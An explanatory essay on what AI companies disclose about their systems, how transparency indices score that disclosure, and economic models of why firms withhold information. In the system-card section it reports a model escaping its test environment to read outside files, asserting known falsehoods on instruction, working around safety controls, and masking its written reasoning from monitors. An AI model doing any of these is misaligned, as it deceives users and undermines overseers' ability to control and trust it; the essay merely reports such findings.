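# What AI companies disclose about their systems, and the limits of voluntary disclosure

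## What AI companies disclose, to whom and in what documents

AI companies disclose information about the systems they build or run, which can cover the training data, the system's abilities, the company's tests, how customers use the system, and what has gone wrong. They publish some of this information on their websites and share some in confidence with customers, governments or outside testers. Nearly all of it originates with the companies, which hold the training data, the full test results and the usage logs, and the law doesn't require much of what they publish. Buyers, regulators and investors therefore rely heavily on what the companies choose to disclose.

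Transparency, a related concept, is the degree to which outsiders can find, understand and use the information they need. A company can disclose a great deal without being very transparent. For example, a two-hundred-page technical report is little help to a patient who wants to know whether software was used in a diagnosis.

### From developer to deployer to affected person

A developer is a company that builds and trains an AI model. Many of today's AI products are built on foundation models, which developers train on broad data so that others can adapt them to many tasks. The most capable models of their time are called frontier models. A deployer is an organisation that uses an AI system in its own work or offers it to others in a product. One company can be both. Anthropic, for example, trains the Claude models and runs the chat service claude.ai. The people affected by an AI system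 include many who never use it.

Suppose a software firm rents a model from a developer, uses it to build a program that drafts letters to patients, and sells the program to a hospital. No one involved has all the information about the program. The developer knows how the model did in its tests, the software firm knows what instructions it has added, the hospital finds out which letters were wrong, and the patient has only the letter.

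The usual problem for companies that build on a model is that the developer's results describe the model in the developer's own set-up. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that safety instructions in claude.ai's system prompt, the standing text that a deployer places ahead of every conversation, improved the model's handling of harmful requests. A software firm that writes its own system prompt cannot count on that improvement and has to run its own tests. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the main safety benchmarks come from the model without the extra safeguards that OpenAI adds in its products. That is a sensible way to measure a model, but few customers will use the model that way. Sometimes the product has no document at all. *AI System Disclosures*, by the US telecommunications agency NTIA, records that Google attached a model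 card to its technical paper on PaLM 2 but had at that point released nothing similar for Bard, the chatbot that ran on it.

Information also has to reach developers from the people who use their models, since developers cannot fix failures they never hear about. Tanjaya and Pratt, in *Documenting the Impacts of Foundation Models*, a report for the non-profit Partnership on AI, sort the obstacles into five groups: a lack of common standards, barriers to sharing and coordination, misaligned incentives, too little infrastructure for passing data along, and the scattered use of open models. The last limits what developers can share, because they have no logs from models that people download and run on their own machines.

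### The main documents

Two papers from 2018 gave AI disclosure its basic formats. One of them, *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues), adapts the datasheet from electronics, where every component comes with a sheet listing its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. The paper's version is a set of questions for whoever makes a data set, covering its purpose, contents, collection, cleaning, distribution and upkeep. The questions include who funded the data set, whether the people in it consented and how much the crowdworkers earned. Gebru and colleagues worded them to discourage yes-or-no answers, and opposed automating the process because they wanted data-set makers to stop and think. They also warned that a datasheet does not prove what a data set contains, a caution that applies to nearly every document a company writes about its own systems.

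A few months later, *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed the model card, a record of one or two pages to accompany each released model. It was a response to errors that had come to light only after release, as when Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student, found that commercial face-recognition systems failed to detect her face. The main part of the card was therefore a set of test results broken down by group, such as age, sex or skin type, and by combinations of groups. The card also covered the model's basic details, its intended and unsuitable uses, the data, ethical considerations and caveats. Mitchell and colleagues, most of them at Google, did not ask anyone to reveal proprietary training techniques, and their template allows that details of training data "may not be possible to provide in practice".

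Developers still use that allowance more than they follow the page limit. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 model cards on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. More than 90% covered the model's architecture, its evaluation metrics and the computing power it needs, but over 80% had nothing on interpretability, meaning how one might understand why the model behaves as it does. *EvalCards* (2025) points out that the model card template predates today's general-purpose models and has a heading for ethics but no dedicated place for safety tests.

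A system card is now usually a long report that a developer publishes with a new model, covering its abilities, tests, risks and safeguards. Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 runs past two hundred pages. The term first meant an overview of a whole system, covering its components, how they interact and how they use people's data. *System-Level Transparency of Machine Learning* (Alsallakh, Cheema and colleagues, 2022) used the term this way at Meta. In *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work*, Meta hoped that both experts and non-experts would understand such an overview. Today's cards also change after publication. OpenAI logged six changes to the Astra card in its first four weeks, including a correction to health-test scores after the company found that it had misconfigured the test. OpenAI deserves credit for making the correction public, but two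 people citing "the Astra card" may be citing different numbers.

Earlier in the process, a company writes a safety framework that sets out which severe risks it will test for, what results would count as dangerous and how it will respond to them. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework. The system card then reports the results for a given model. OpenAI judged that Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, so its framework required safeguards even for internal deployment, meaning the company's own use of the model.

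Other documents cover what happens after release. Usage studies show what people do with a model, by country, industry or task, and sometimes how long they spend with it. Threat reports describe misuse that the company found and stopped. *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience* (Allison-Hope and Wallace, 2026) describes Anthropic's September 2026 report, whose cases included a domestic surveillance system in Mali that monitored roughly 25 million SIM cards. An incident report describes a particular failure, its effects and the response. Companies sometimes disclose incidents in other documents instead. The Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 card, for example, includes a case in which an outside tester saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in its test environment to read files outside it. Anthropic rated the incident low in severity.

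Reports to investors describe the company more than any one model. They cover financial risks and prospects, and who in management and on the board is responsible for them. In 2026, Partnership on AI published draft recommendations on what these reports should include about AI. The recommendations are for companies that use AI as well as those that build it.

### Who reads them, and what stays confidential

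Allison-Hope and Wallace argue that companies should begin with the decision each reader has to make. (Wallace works for Partnership on AI and Allison-Hope consults for it, so both have a stake in better corporate reporting.) To allocate capital, an investor needs to know how AI affects a company's financial position. To make policy and enforce rules, a government needs evidence of effects on society and the economy. Civil-society groups look for information about harm to people, and researchers look for anything that helps make the technology safer. Benchmark scores may help a researcher or a customer but be almost useless to an investor. Allison-Hope and Wallace conclude that no single report will serve everyone. That seems right, and it is a reason not to put everything into one ever-longer system card. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes keeping one set of evaluation records and displaying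 it differently to different types of reader.

Some intermediaries summarize and assess system cards for other readers. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) went through OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) for newsletter readers, quoting and judging the parts that seemed new and skipping those that looked as expected. Many people probably encounter system cards only through summaries like this.

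Companies serve the people affected by their systems least of any audience. Mitchell and colleagues included these people among the audiences for model cards, since a person harmed by a model might use its card to seek a remedy. To do so, the person must know that a model was involved and which one, and only the deployer can provide that information, because the developer's card cannot.

Companies also disclose information outside public documents. Customers can learn things under contract that a company would not publish. Outside assessors, who are independent of the company and examine its models or practices, may get access to the model itself. Anthropic lets external evaluators test versions with and without the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests, and it uses their findings when deciding whether to launch. OpenAI's Astra card includes sections on evaluations by the UK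 AI Security Institute, a government body, and Apollo Research, a safety organisation. Governments can receive material that would be dangerous to publish, such as details of how a model might help with a weapon.

Confidential disclosure can be more detailed than public disclosure, but the public has to take its results on trust. Companies often compromise by publishing a document with some parts removed. The Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 card, for example, links to a redacted version of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, which assesses the dangers from the company's models more broadly. Readers of that version can follow the general argument but cannot judge whether the missing passages would weaken it.

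### From free choice to legal duty

When disclosure is voluntary, a company can disclose less about its next model. Meta's model card for LLaMA broke the training data down by source, with 67% from one filtered web collection and 4.5% from the code site GitHub. According to NTIA, Meta said only that LLaMA 2 was trained on a new mix of publicly available data that excluded data from Meta's own products and services.

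A public pledge makes such a retreat more embarrassing. In July 2023, seven leading AI companies pledged at the White House to be more open about security testing, risk management, and the abilities and limits of their systems, among other commitments. But customers and citizens can do little to enforce such a pledge if a company breaks it.

The parties to a contract learn more than the public does. A large buyer can make disclosure a condition of purchase and refuse to sign until it has seen the test results. Developers can also set terms for their suppliers and customers. Anthropic writes its standards for the wellbeing of crowd workers into its contracts with the platforms that supply them. It gives direct access to Mythos 5.1 only to organisations and individuals it has vetted, so those customers have to disclose something to the developer. Outsiders may never see any of these terms.

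In *Disclosure Dilemmas*, Graham warns against expecting quick results from disclosure laws. The US securities acts of 1933 and 1934, the foundation of modern financial reporting, at first set no standard format and left out railroads and banks. Investors came to value the reports, accountants and auditors developed an interest in them, and a series of crises led Congress to tighten the rules. Graham argues that a disclosure law improves only if people keep using the information and fighting over its quality.

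Safety frameworks began as companies' own policies, but California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, now requires large frontier developers to publish one and follow it. A company that breaks its published framework now risks a penalty as well as bad press. The act also lets developers publish the required information about a new model in a system card. Anthropic has responded by keeping two documents. Its Responsible Scaling Policy contains its own commitments, and a separate Frontier Compliance Framework explains how it meets the California act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The legal duty presumably applies to the second, so it matters which document contains a given promise.

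### One system card, three readers

Anthropic published the card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026. The two are the same model with different safeguards. Fable is for general use, and Mythos is for vetted users in fields such as biology.

A customer choosing a model for office work learns several useful things from the card. Fable's cybersecurity filters will block some harmless requests, though fewer than Fable 5's did at launch. On factual questions without access to sources, Mythos 5.1 declines to answer less often than Mythos 5, so it gives more right answers and more wrong ones. When the stakes look low, it is also more likely than other recent Claude models to follow a system prompt instruction to assert something it knows is false. The customer still lacks an error rate for its own work, with its own documents and instructions. The information also dates quickly. Anthropic's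 *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the successors ten weeks later.

A researcher finds more, including results unfavorable to the company. Anthropic classed one test, on running influence campaigns, as inconclusive, partly because it used simulated targets instead of people. It reported that the model is unusually good at controlling what its written reasoning reveals, and took this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. During internal use, monitoring caught the model working around safety controls in fewer than 0.01% of completions. The summary doesn't give the total number of completions, so this could still be a large number of cases. Anthropic ran most of the tests in-house, and some require a version of the model without safeguards, which outside researchers ordinarily can't obtain. A single paragraph covers training data, and it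 mentions "a proprietary mix" of public information, public and private data sets and synthetic data. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI on the earlier Fable 5 and Mythos 5, listed the parameter count, architecture, training data and methods as undisclosed.

Anthropic's paragraph on crowd workers is even less informative when compared with the old datasheet question about pay. Anthropic writes that it works only with platforms that share its belief in fair compensation, but it gives no amount. Such omissions are common. *ES-Trace* (2026) scored 26 model cards on 20 aspects of ethical sourcing and found no evidence in 55% of cases, with social and labour questions among the most neglected.

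The card gives a regulator Anthropic's judgements and some of the reasons for them. Anthropic concluded, with stated uncertainty, that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to make a new one. It raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", citing recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. The card also names the Irish company responsible for the models in Europe. To check Anthropic's judgements, the regulator would need the unredacted Risk Report and the underlying results. It also has no common scale for comparing them with other companies' judgements. For example, Anthropic described its model's cyber abilities as the strongest of any it had released, and supported this with benchmark scores. Two days later, OpenAI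 rated Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, a level OpenAI defined itself. Nobody could tell from those two statements which model was more dangerous.

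## How disclosure is scored and what the scores show

Comparing companies on openness requires someone outside them to write the questions, and two groups do this regularly. Researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT produce the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which counts how many of 100 specified pieces of information a developer has made public. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from powerful technology, produces the AI Safety Index. It collects experts' grades for companies' safety practices, including how openly they share information.

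### How the Foundation Model Transparency Index works

An indicator in this index consists of a name, a one-line question, notes on what would answer it and an example of a good answer. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, group the 100 indicators into three domains that follow a model from its making to its use:

- 34 "upstream" indicators cover what goes into a model, such as data, labour and computing power.
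- 30 "model" indicators cover its design, abilities, risks, safeguards and release.
- 36 "downstream" indicators cover who uses it, under what rules, and how the developer watches for trouble.

Each indicator is worth one point, regardless of its importance. Publishing terms of use, which every company in the index does, earns as much as revealing what a model cost to build, which only two do.

The team selects companies with prominent models, tries to include different regions, business types and kinds of model, and leaves out universities and non-profits. In April 2025 it asked 23 companies to report on all 100 indicators for one flagship model, and seven agreed. The team then wrote reports itself for six companies that it considered too important to omit, searching their websites, code repositories, model cards, research papers and regulatory filings. It gave credit only for what a company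 had published about itself, so a newspaper's account of a data deal did not count. Seven others declined, including Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia. One company said that it did not see itself as an AI developer.

Two team members then independently scored every company on every indicator. They agreed in 89.4% of the 1,300 cases and settled the other 138 by discussion. Each company received its draft scores and had a week to make a first response, which often led to long email exchanges and meetings. On average, companies clarified, corrected or added to their answers on about 19 indicators. The average score rose by almost 10 points during this stage, which is nearly a quarter of the final average. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, gained 19 points. Companies can therefore raise their scores by persisting in these exchanges, but the public also gains because the team publishes the finished reports.

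The indicator "Data acquisition methods", which covers how a developer acquires the data for its model, shows how strict the scoring can be. In the *OpenAI Transparency Report* from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), OpenAI answers for its o3 model with a passage from the system card. The passage describes the training data as including public information from the internet, information from partners, and information that users, human trainers and researchers provided or generated. The CRFM team gave this a 0, though many readers would accept it as an answer, probably because the word "including" leaves room for methods that OpenAI didn't mention. There is no half mark, so OpenAI scored the same here as Mistral, which got 0 in the whole upstream domain.

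### Three editions

The first edition, in October 2023, scored ten companies on what they had already made public. The average score was 37 and the highest was 54. For the second, in May 2024, the team asked companies to submit reports, and 14 did. The average rose to 58 and the highest score to 85. In the third, published in December 2025, the average for 13 companies fell to 40.69, although IBM set a record of 95. No 2026 edition had appeared by early December 2026, so the newest scores describe flagship models from May 2025, which most of these companies have since replaced.

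| Company | Model | 2025 score | Change from 2024 | Weights | Who wrote the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Granite 3.3 | 95 | +31 | Open | Company |
| Writer | Palmyra X5 | 72 | +16 | Closed | Company |
| AI21 Labs | Jamba 1.6 | 66 | Down by less than 10 | Open | Company |
| Anthropic | Claude 4 | 46 | −5 | Closed | Index team |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 | 41 | −6 | Closed | Company |
| Amazon | Nova Premier | 39 | −2 | Closed | Company |
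| OpenAI | o3 | 35 | −14 | Closed | Company |
| DeepSeek | R1 | 32 | New | Open | Index team |
| Meta | Llama 4 | 31 | −29 | Open | Company |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3 | 26 | New | Open | Index team |
| Mistral | Medium 3 | 18 | −37 | Closed | Index team |
| Midjourney | V7 | 14 | New | Closed | Index team |
| xAI | Grok 3 | 14 | New | Closed | Index team |

(A model has open weights if anyone can download the numbers that make it work.)

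Wan and colleagues see three clusters in these results. IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs average 78, the seven companies from Anthropic to Alibaba average 36, and Mistral, Midjourney and xAI average 15. The order has changed a good deal. Among the six companies in all three editions, Meta has fallen from first in 2023 to last, and OpenAI from second to second-to-last.

Scores vary most upstream, where IBM earned all 34 points and Midjourney and Mistral earned none. Wan and colleagues conclude that openness depends mostly on how much a company cares about it, since current conditions neither force companies to disclose nor stop them. I think that is about half right. IBM's score shows that a company can answer these questions and stay in business. But the developers whose models probably took the most computing power disclose the least about it. IBM is not competing to build models on that scale,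 so its example is weaker evidence of how much disclosure would hurt OpenAI or Google.

### Did disclosure really decline?

Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) announced the 2025 results. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) repeated the finding of a decline but omitted the change in questions from its summary. The average fell by 17 points, mostly because the researchers changed which companies they scored.

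Nine companies appear in both the 2024 and 2025 editions. Their average fell five or six points, from about 55 to 49, and the median change was about the same. The four newcomers averaged 21.5, which pulled the overall average down to 41. About three more points of the drop in the overall average came from the departure of five companies whose scores had raised the 2024 average.

Even the fall of five or six points is hard to interpret, because the indicators changed too. The team kept only nine of the 100, adapted 36 and wrote 55 new ones. It deliberately made some of them harder. The old index gave a point for "any clear, but potentially incomplete, description of multiple capabilities", so a developer could score by stating that its language model generated text. The new index requires a list of the abilities that the developer specifically trained for in the later stages of building the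 model. A developer now also has to publish the code and prompts to earn a point for a reproducible test.

Other changes made the index easier. Developers now have to name only their five largest data sources of each kind, whereas earlier editions asked about all of them. If a cloud supplier holds the energy figures, a developer can earn the point by saying so and naming the supplier. The new edition was probably still harder overall, because the team set out to make it harder and companies had already had two rounds of practice on the old questions, but nobody has measured how much harder.

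The rise in 2024 has a similar weakness. That year companies could include new information in their reports, and they did so for an average of 16.6 indicators. Some of the improvement was real disclosure prompted by the index, but a team working only from public documents, as in 2023, would not have found it. The three averages of 37, 58 and 41 therefore come from somewhat different measurements and are weak evidence of a trend.

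Comparing companies within the 2025 edition helps more. Every company faced the same new questions, and Google, Amazon, Meta and OpenAI wrote their own reports in both years. Google lost six points and Amazon two, while Meta lost 29 and OpenAI 14. Harder questions alone do not easily explain that difference. The reason for Mistral's 37-point fall is less clear, because the company did not write its own report in 2025 and the index had moved from Mistral 7B, which has open weights, to Medium 3, which does not.

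The best evidence of decline is information that a company once gave and later withheld. Wan and colleagues found several cases:

- In 2024 AI21 Labs reported that it had trained its model on 1.2 trillion tokens (fragments of words). It also gave figures for computing power, energy and carbon emissions. In 2025 it disclosed none of these.
- OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its provider of computing power in 2024, and gave no provider in 2025.
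- Meta published the categories of harmful behaviour that it had considered for Llama 2. It published no such list for Llama 4, and no technical report either.
- OpenAI's system card for GPT-4 explained how reviewers and automated systems enforced its usage policies. The card for o3 has much less on the subject.

No change in scoring rules could have caused these. A few of the other examples are weaker. In 2024 Meta said it had used 16,000 Nvidia A100 chips. In 2025 it gave the type of chip and a total of 7.38 million hours of use, but not the number of chips. Wan and colleagues count this as a partial regression, but total hours are a better indicator of the scale of training than a chip count. Wan and colleagues also give examples rather than a full tally, so the size of the decline is unknown. I think that several large developers, Meta above all, disclosed less in 2025 than in 2024, and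 that the 17-point figure shouldn't be used to measure the decline.

### Which companies score well

Companies that sell mainly to other businesses averaged 68 in 2025. Those that serve both businesses and consumers averaged 30, and the two that the index classes as consumer companies, Meta and Midjourney, averaged 22.5. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers want more information because they take on some of a model's risks when they build it into a product. IBM advertises its models on these grounds. But Amazon, which also sells mainly to businesses, scored only 39.

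Developers with open weights averaged 50, against 35 for the rest. The gap comes entirely from the high scorers IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, without which both groups average about 30. Releasing the weights lets people run and study a model, but it does not show where the data came from or who uses the product. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, among the best-known open developers, all finished in the bottom half.

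Companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54, while those that left the work to the index team averaged 25. The first group may be more open in general, or they may have told the team things that it could not have found. To separate these explanations, Wan and colleagues looked at six indicators that depend on something public, such as released code. Companies with their own reports averaged 4.6 points out of six and the others 3.5, a much smaller gap. But every company earned two of the six points, for its terms of use and its log of changes. On the other four indicators, the averages are 2.6 and 1.5, which looks like a real difference in openness, so both explanations probably hold.

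A sample of 13 companies is too small to support much more analysis. IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs all sell to businesses and wrote their own reports, and two of them release their weights, so the same few companies account for every pattern. IBM also followed the team's example answers very closely, which is sensible and may have raised its score. Stanford has partnerships with IBM and Google. The researchers say these did not affect the scores, and they publish the companies' reports, so anyone can check IBM's answers.

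Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all scored between 31 and 46. All five belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety. Wan and colleagues propose that companies like these want to avoid the embarrassment of a very low rank but gain little from a high one. They have no evidence that the Forum coordinates what its members disclose. Their theory fits the detailed scores fairly well. Forum members do worse than other companies upstream, where an answer might help a competitor, and slightly better downstream, where a company with enough staff can earn points by writing policies. Microsoft, another member, declined to take part and received no score, so it also avoided a low one. Meta fits the theory less well because it let its score fall by almost half, which suggests that fear of a bad ranking restrains these companies only weakly, if at all.

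### Grades from experts

Unlike the Stanford index, which counts, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) relies on expert judgement. For the Summer 2026 edition, the institute's staff gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 on nine companies, covering 37 indicators in six domains. They also surveyed the companies, and five responded. Seven outside experts then gave each company a letter grade in the domains they knew, weighing the indicators as they thought best. The institute averaged the grades and kept the individual ones confidential. Anthropic had the highest overall score, 2.66 on a scale that runs to 4.3, and Mistral had the lowest, 0.33.

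The table compares grades for information sharing, one of the domains, with the Stanford scores of the eight companies in both indexes. The ninth company graded, the Chinese developer Z.ai, received a D.

| Company | Stanford score, 2025 | Information sharing, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 46 | B+ |
| Google | 41 | B− |
| OpenAI | 35 | B− |
| DeepSeek | 32 | D− |
| Meta | 31 | D+ |
| Alibaba | 26 | D |
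| Mistral | 18 | D− |
| xAI | 14 | D |

Of the companies listed, the same three lead in both columns, which is somewhat reassuring. The top three in the Stanford index are missing because the institute selects companies at or near the frontier of ability. The columns differ most on DeepSeek, which scored more than twice as high as xAI in the Stanford index but received a lower grade from the experts.

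Differences in the questions explain most of this. DeepSeek earned many of its Stanford points by describing its model, hardware and training time, which the institute's ten indicators for information sharing don't cover. Two of those indicators cover whether a company publishes its system prompts and a specification of how its models should behave. Anthropic is the only company that publishes both, so it can earn a B+ from the institute despite scoring at most three of Stanford's 34 upstream points. xAI has released some of its system prompts, and DeepSeek has released neither kind of document.

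Other indicators in the domain measure something other than disclosure. Companies get credit for signing the EU's code of practice, for answering the institute's own survey, and for endorsing a 2025 statement that called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is scientific consensus that it is safe. The experts also considered lobbying, and criticised OpenAI for its shifting positions on state AI laws. These are reasonable criteria, but a company could publish everything it knows and still lose marks for opposing a bill, so the grade is a poor guide to how much information is available.

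The indexes also differ in timing, since the Stanford team was finishing its scores in late 2025 and the institute's evidence runs to June 2026. The institute's index is easier to compare over time because it kept 35 indicators from its previous edition. But a change in grade may still come from the judges, since they apply no fixed weights and one of them is new.

### True, useful, and followed by safer conduct?

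Neither index checks whether a company's statements are true. The Future of Life Institute says it has to assume official reports are truthful, which it calls a significant limitation. The Stanford team awards points for what a company states. IBM, for example, earned a point for publishing the results of its own risk tests in seven categories, from explicit content to leaks of personal information. An outsider would have to rerun the tests to check those results.

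A disclosure can also earn a point while telling the reader very little. For example, a developer may explain that its cloud supplier holds the energy figures, which tells the reader whom to ask but doesn't provide the figures. The stricter 2025 indicators addressed some of the emptiest answers, but the index cannot measure whether the information would help anyone make a better decision.

Disclosure scores are an even weaker guide to conduct. A developer can earn a Stanford point by disclosing a policy that protects whistleblowers. The institute's experts looked at what had happened to people who spoke up, and judged that the records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba did not match their policies. They were harshest about Meta, which had a reasonable policy but was enforcing an agreement that barred a person from criticising the company. The institute also found that leading developers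 had published fuller safety frameworks while weakening their pledges to pause.

Low scores are ambiguous as well. A company may have poor practices, or good ones that it doesn't disclose, and the Future of Life Institute admits that it often can't tell which. The institute also bases its indicators on what companies disclose. For instance, it doesn't assess how much they spend on protecting their models from theft, because they rarely publish it.

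### Automated scoring

The Stanford index takes a year of work and depends on companies' cooperation, which is declining. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that 74% of the companies the team contacted agreed to submit reports in 2024, but only 30% did in 2025. The team now has to do more of the searching itself, which is the easiest part of the work to automate.

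Wan and colleagues tested an AI agent on the six companies that had not written reports. They built it on Claude 4, itself one of the models in the index, and gave it the same indicators and the same restriction to companies' own publications. The agent could make up to ten searches per indicator and read whole PDF documents. For each company, it missed information that the researchers had found on an average of eight indicators, and found information that they had missed on an average of 13. Its finds outnumbered its misses for five of the companies and equaled them for Alibaba.

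The agent did best on downstream indicators, where the answers are scattered over many web pages. It did worse than the researchers on upstream indicators, probably because those answers require close reading of a few technical documents. It also returned irrelevant material that looked relevant, and sorting this out often took expert knowledge. The agent proposed a score for each indicator, but the team ignored these scores and made its own decisions. The trial used a model from mid-2025, and current models would very likely do better.

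Cheap searches by AI agents would let researchers score every new system card in the week it came out, instead of one flagship model per company every year or so. They would also make it practical to cover hundreds of smaller developers, whose model cards researchers now study only in samples. But agents can't find information that companies haven't published. For 59% of the upstream indicators, the only companies that scored in 2025 had written their own reports.

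## Why companies withhold information

Mistral and Midjourney earned none of the 34 points that the 2025 Stanford index offered for explaining what goes into a model. A well-known argument in economics implies that such silence should be rare, but it depends on conditions that AI companies and their customers mostly don't meet. According to the argument, if buyers know that a company could prove its product was good, they will take silence as a sign that the product is bad, so almost every company will do better by disclosing.

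### The unraveling argument

Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published the argument in 1981, and economists call the result unraveling. Suppose many companies sell a product whose quality ranges evenly from 0 to 100. Each company knows its own quality and can prove it. Buyers pay a price equal to the quality they expect, so a product with a proven quality of 70 sells for 70. A product of unknown quality sells for the average quality of all the products it might be.

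If quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100 and every company stays silent, buyers pay each company the average, 50. A company with a quality of 80 would gain 30 by proving it, and every other company above 50 would gain something too. Once those companies disclose, buyers know that a silent company has a quality between 0 and 50, so they pay it only 25. Companies between 25 and 50 then gain by disclosing, which lowers the payment to silent companies to 12.5. This continues until only a company at 0 has no reason to disclose, and buyers know every company's quality without a law requiring disclosure. It can all happen at once, since buyers and companies can work out the whole sequence at the start.

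The conditions are demanding:

- Companies can leave things out, but they cannot lie.
- A company can prove any true claim about its product, at no cost.
- Buyers know that the company has the information.
- Buyers understand what silence implies and act on it.
- Every company gains when others think better of its product.

*From Design to Disclosure* (Ali, Kleiner and Zhang, 2024) studies cases where the last condition fails. If a buyer proves to a monopolist how much she is willing to pay, the monopolist will charge exactly that, so she does better to stay vague. Ali and colleagues find a wide range of stable outcomes in such cases, including complete silence. AI developers are sometimes in the buyer's position. A developer that published how much a newspaper's archive had improved its model would help the newspaper ask for more money next time. Developers also have audiences that want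 different things. A high score on a hacking test may attract security firms and alarm a regulator, so it isn't obvious whether the developer would want people to overestimate or underestimate its model's hacking ability.

### Costs, missing results and trusting readers

In 1983 the accounting scholar Robert Verrecchia worked out what happens when disclosure has a cost, *c*. Suppose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100 and buyers pay a price equal to the quality they expect. A company of quality *t* that discloses keeps *t* − *c*. If every company below *t* stays silent, buyers pay each of them the average, *t*/2. A company is indifferent between disclosing and staying silent when these amounts are equal, at *t* = 2*c*. If disclosure costs 10, every company below 20 stays silent and receives 10. A company of quality 15 would keep only 5 if it disclosed. At a cost of 50, no company discloses.

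Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026), in *Random Disclosure Costs*, count the work of making a claim credible, the use that competitors might make of it, and trouble with courts or regulators as costs of disclosure. They also warn that a cost doesn't always lead to silence. If the worst products are bad enough, buyers may think so poorly of a silent company that even an expensive disclosure is worth making. Costs also differ between companies in ways that outsiders can't see. Bertomeu and colleagues tested this on managers' published earnings forecasts and found many that contained bad news, which a model with one fixed cost rules out. Developers' system cards contain bad news too. Anthropic, for example, reported in September 2026 that it had raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from its models. That may mean only that the disclosure cost Anthropic less than it would have cost another developer.

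Ronald Dye, also an accounting scholar, found a different obstacle to disclosure in 1985. Disclosure is free in his model, but some companies have no result to show and cannot prove it. A company with a poor result can therefore stay silent, because outsiders cannot tell it apart from a company with no result.

In a group of 100 companies, fifty have no test result, and their average quality is 50. Of the other fifty, the 21 with results below about 41 stay silent, and their average quality is 21. The 71 silent companies together average about 41, so buyers pay 41 for any of them, and a company with a result of 35 is better off saying nothing. Only 29 companies disclose. Companies with poor results can hide among the untested even when few companies are untested. If only one company in ten lacks a result, those with results below 24 still stay silent.

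The two obstacles can operate together, and Bertomeu and colleagues give an equation for this. If disclosure costs 10 and half the companies lack a result, the cut-off rises to about 52. Just over three-quarters of the companies then stay silent, although about two-thirds of the silent ones have no result to disclose.

Dye's obstacle is probably the more serious one for AI safety, because outsiders rarely know which tests a developer has run and often don't know how many times it ran them. Jiang (2019), in *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces*, studies this problem using hedge funds, which trade privately for a while before they take outside money. Investors don't know when the private period began, so a manager can drop the early months and publish only the recent record. Jiang finds that some managers include early losses they could have cut. If all managers with poor records published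 nothing, investors would think so badly of an empty record that a manager with a slightly poor one would do better to show it. If the same reasoning holds for system cards, a few unfavourable results in one are weak evidence that the developer has included all the unfavourable ones.

Unraveling also requires suspicious readers. In an experiment reported in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), some participants chose whether to send private information to others. Senders disclosed good news and withheld bad news, and many receivers were not suspicious enough when senders sent nothing. Senders predicted receivers' reactions fairly accurately, and those who expected trusting receivers withheld more. Receivers made these mistakes when they did not get repeated feedback.

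In the market with qualities from 0 to 100, suppose that half the buyers assume a silent company is average and pay 50, while the other half correctly infer the average quality of silent companies and pay that. If a company's revenue is the average of what the two groups would pay, companies below 33 stay silent, even though disclosure is free and every company has a result. People who use AI products get little feedback that would correct the mistaken assumption, because a customer who buys a model without published safety results seldom learns what the results were.

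### Hygiene grades in Los Angeles

The argument is hard to test in a real market because researchers usually can't see what silent companies know. Los Angeles restaurants are a partial exception. In December 1997, a month after a local television station used hidden cameras to show dirty restaurant kitchens, the county passed an ordinance on hygiene grades. From January 1998 inspectors gave every restaurant a card with an A for a score of 90 or more, a B for 80 to 89 or a C for 70 to 79. Restaurants had to display the card only where the ordinance applied, and the county's incorporated cities could decide whether to adopt it. Some cities took months to adopt it, and until then their restaurants could choose not to display a bad grade.

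*The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, by Jin and Leslie, compared restaurants' hygiene inspection scores under compulsory and voluntary display of grades. Scores rose by an average of 4.40 points where display was compulsory and 3.25 points where it was voluntary. Jin and Leslie don't regard this result as strong evidence for or against unraveling. Restaurants that were free to hide their grades improved almost as much as those that weren't, which is consistent with unraveling. But most of the cities that had not adopted the ordinance did so within the year, and restaurants may have been preparing for that. The comparison also measures hygiene and doesn't directly show how many restaurants displayed a bad grade.

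Their figures on revenue fit the theory less well. Under compulsory display, restaurants with an A took in 5.7% more than before the cards existed, while those with a C took in about 1% less. Under voluntary display, restaurants with an A gained only 3.3%, and those with a B or C did not do measurably worse than those with an A. Jin and Leslie suggest that news reports had stressed the compulsory rule without explaining that display was optional in many cities. Diners who don't know that a restaurant has a choice can't draw conclusions from a missing card. The participants in the 2021 experiment made a similar mistake under much simpler conditions.

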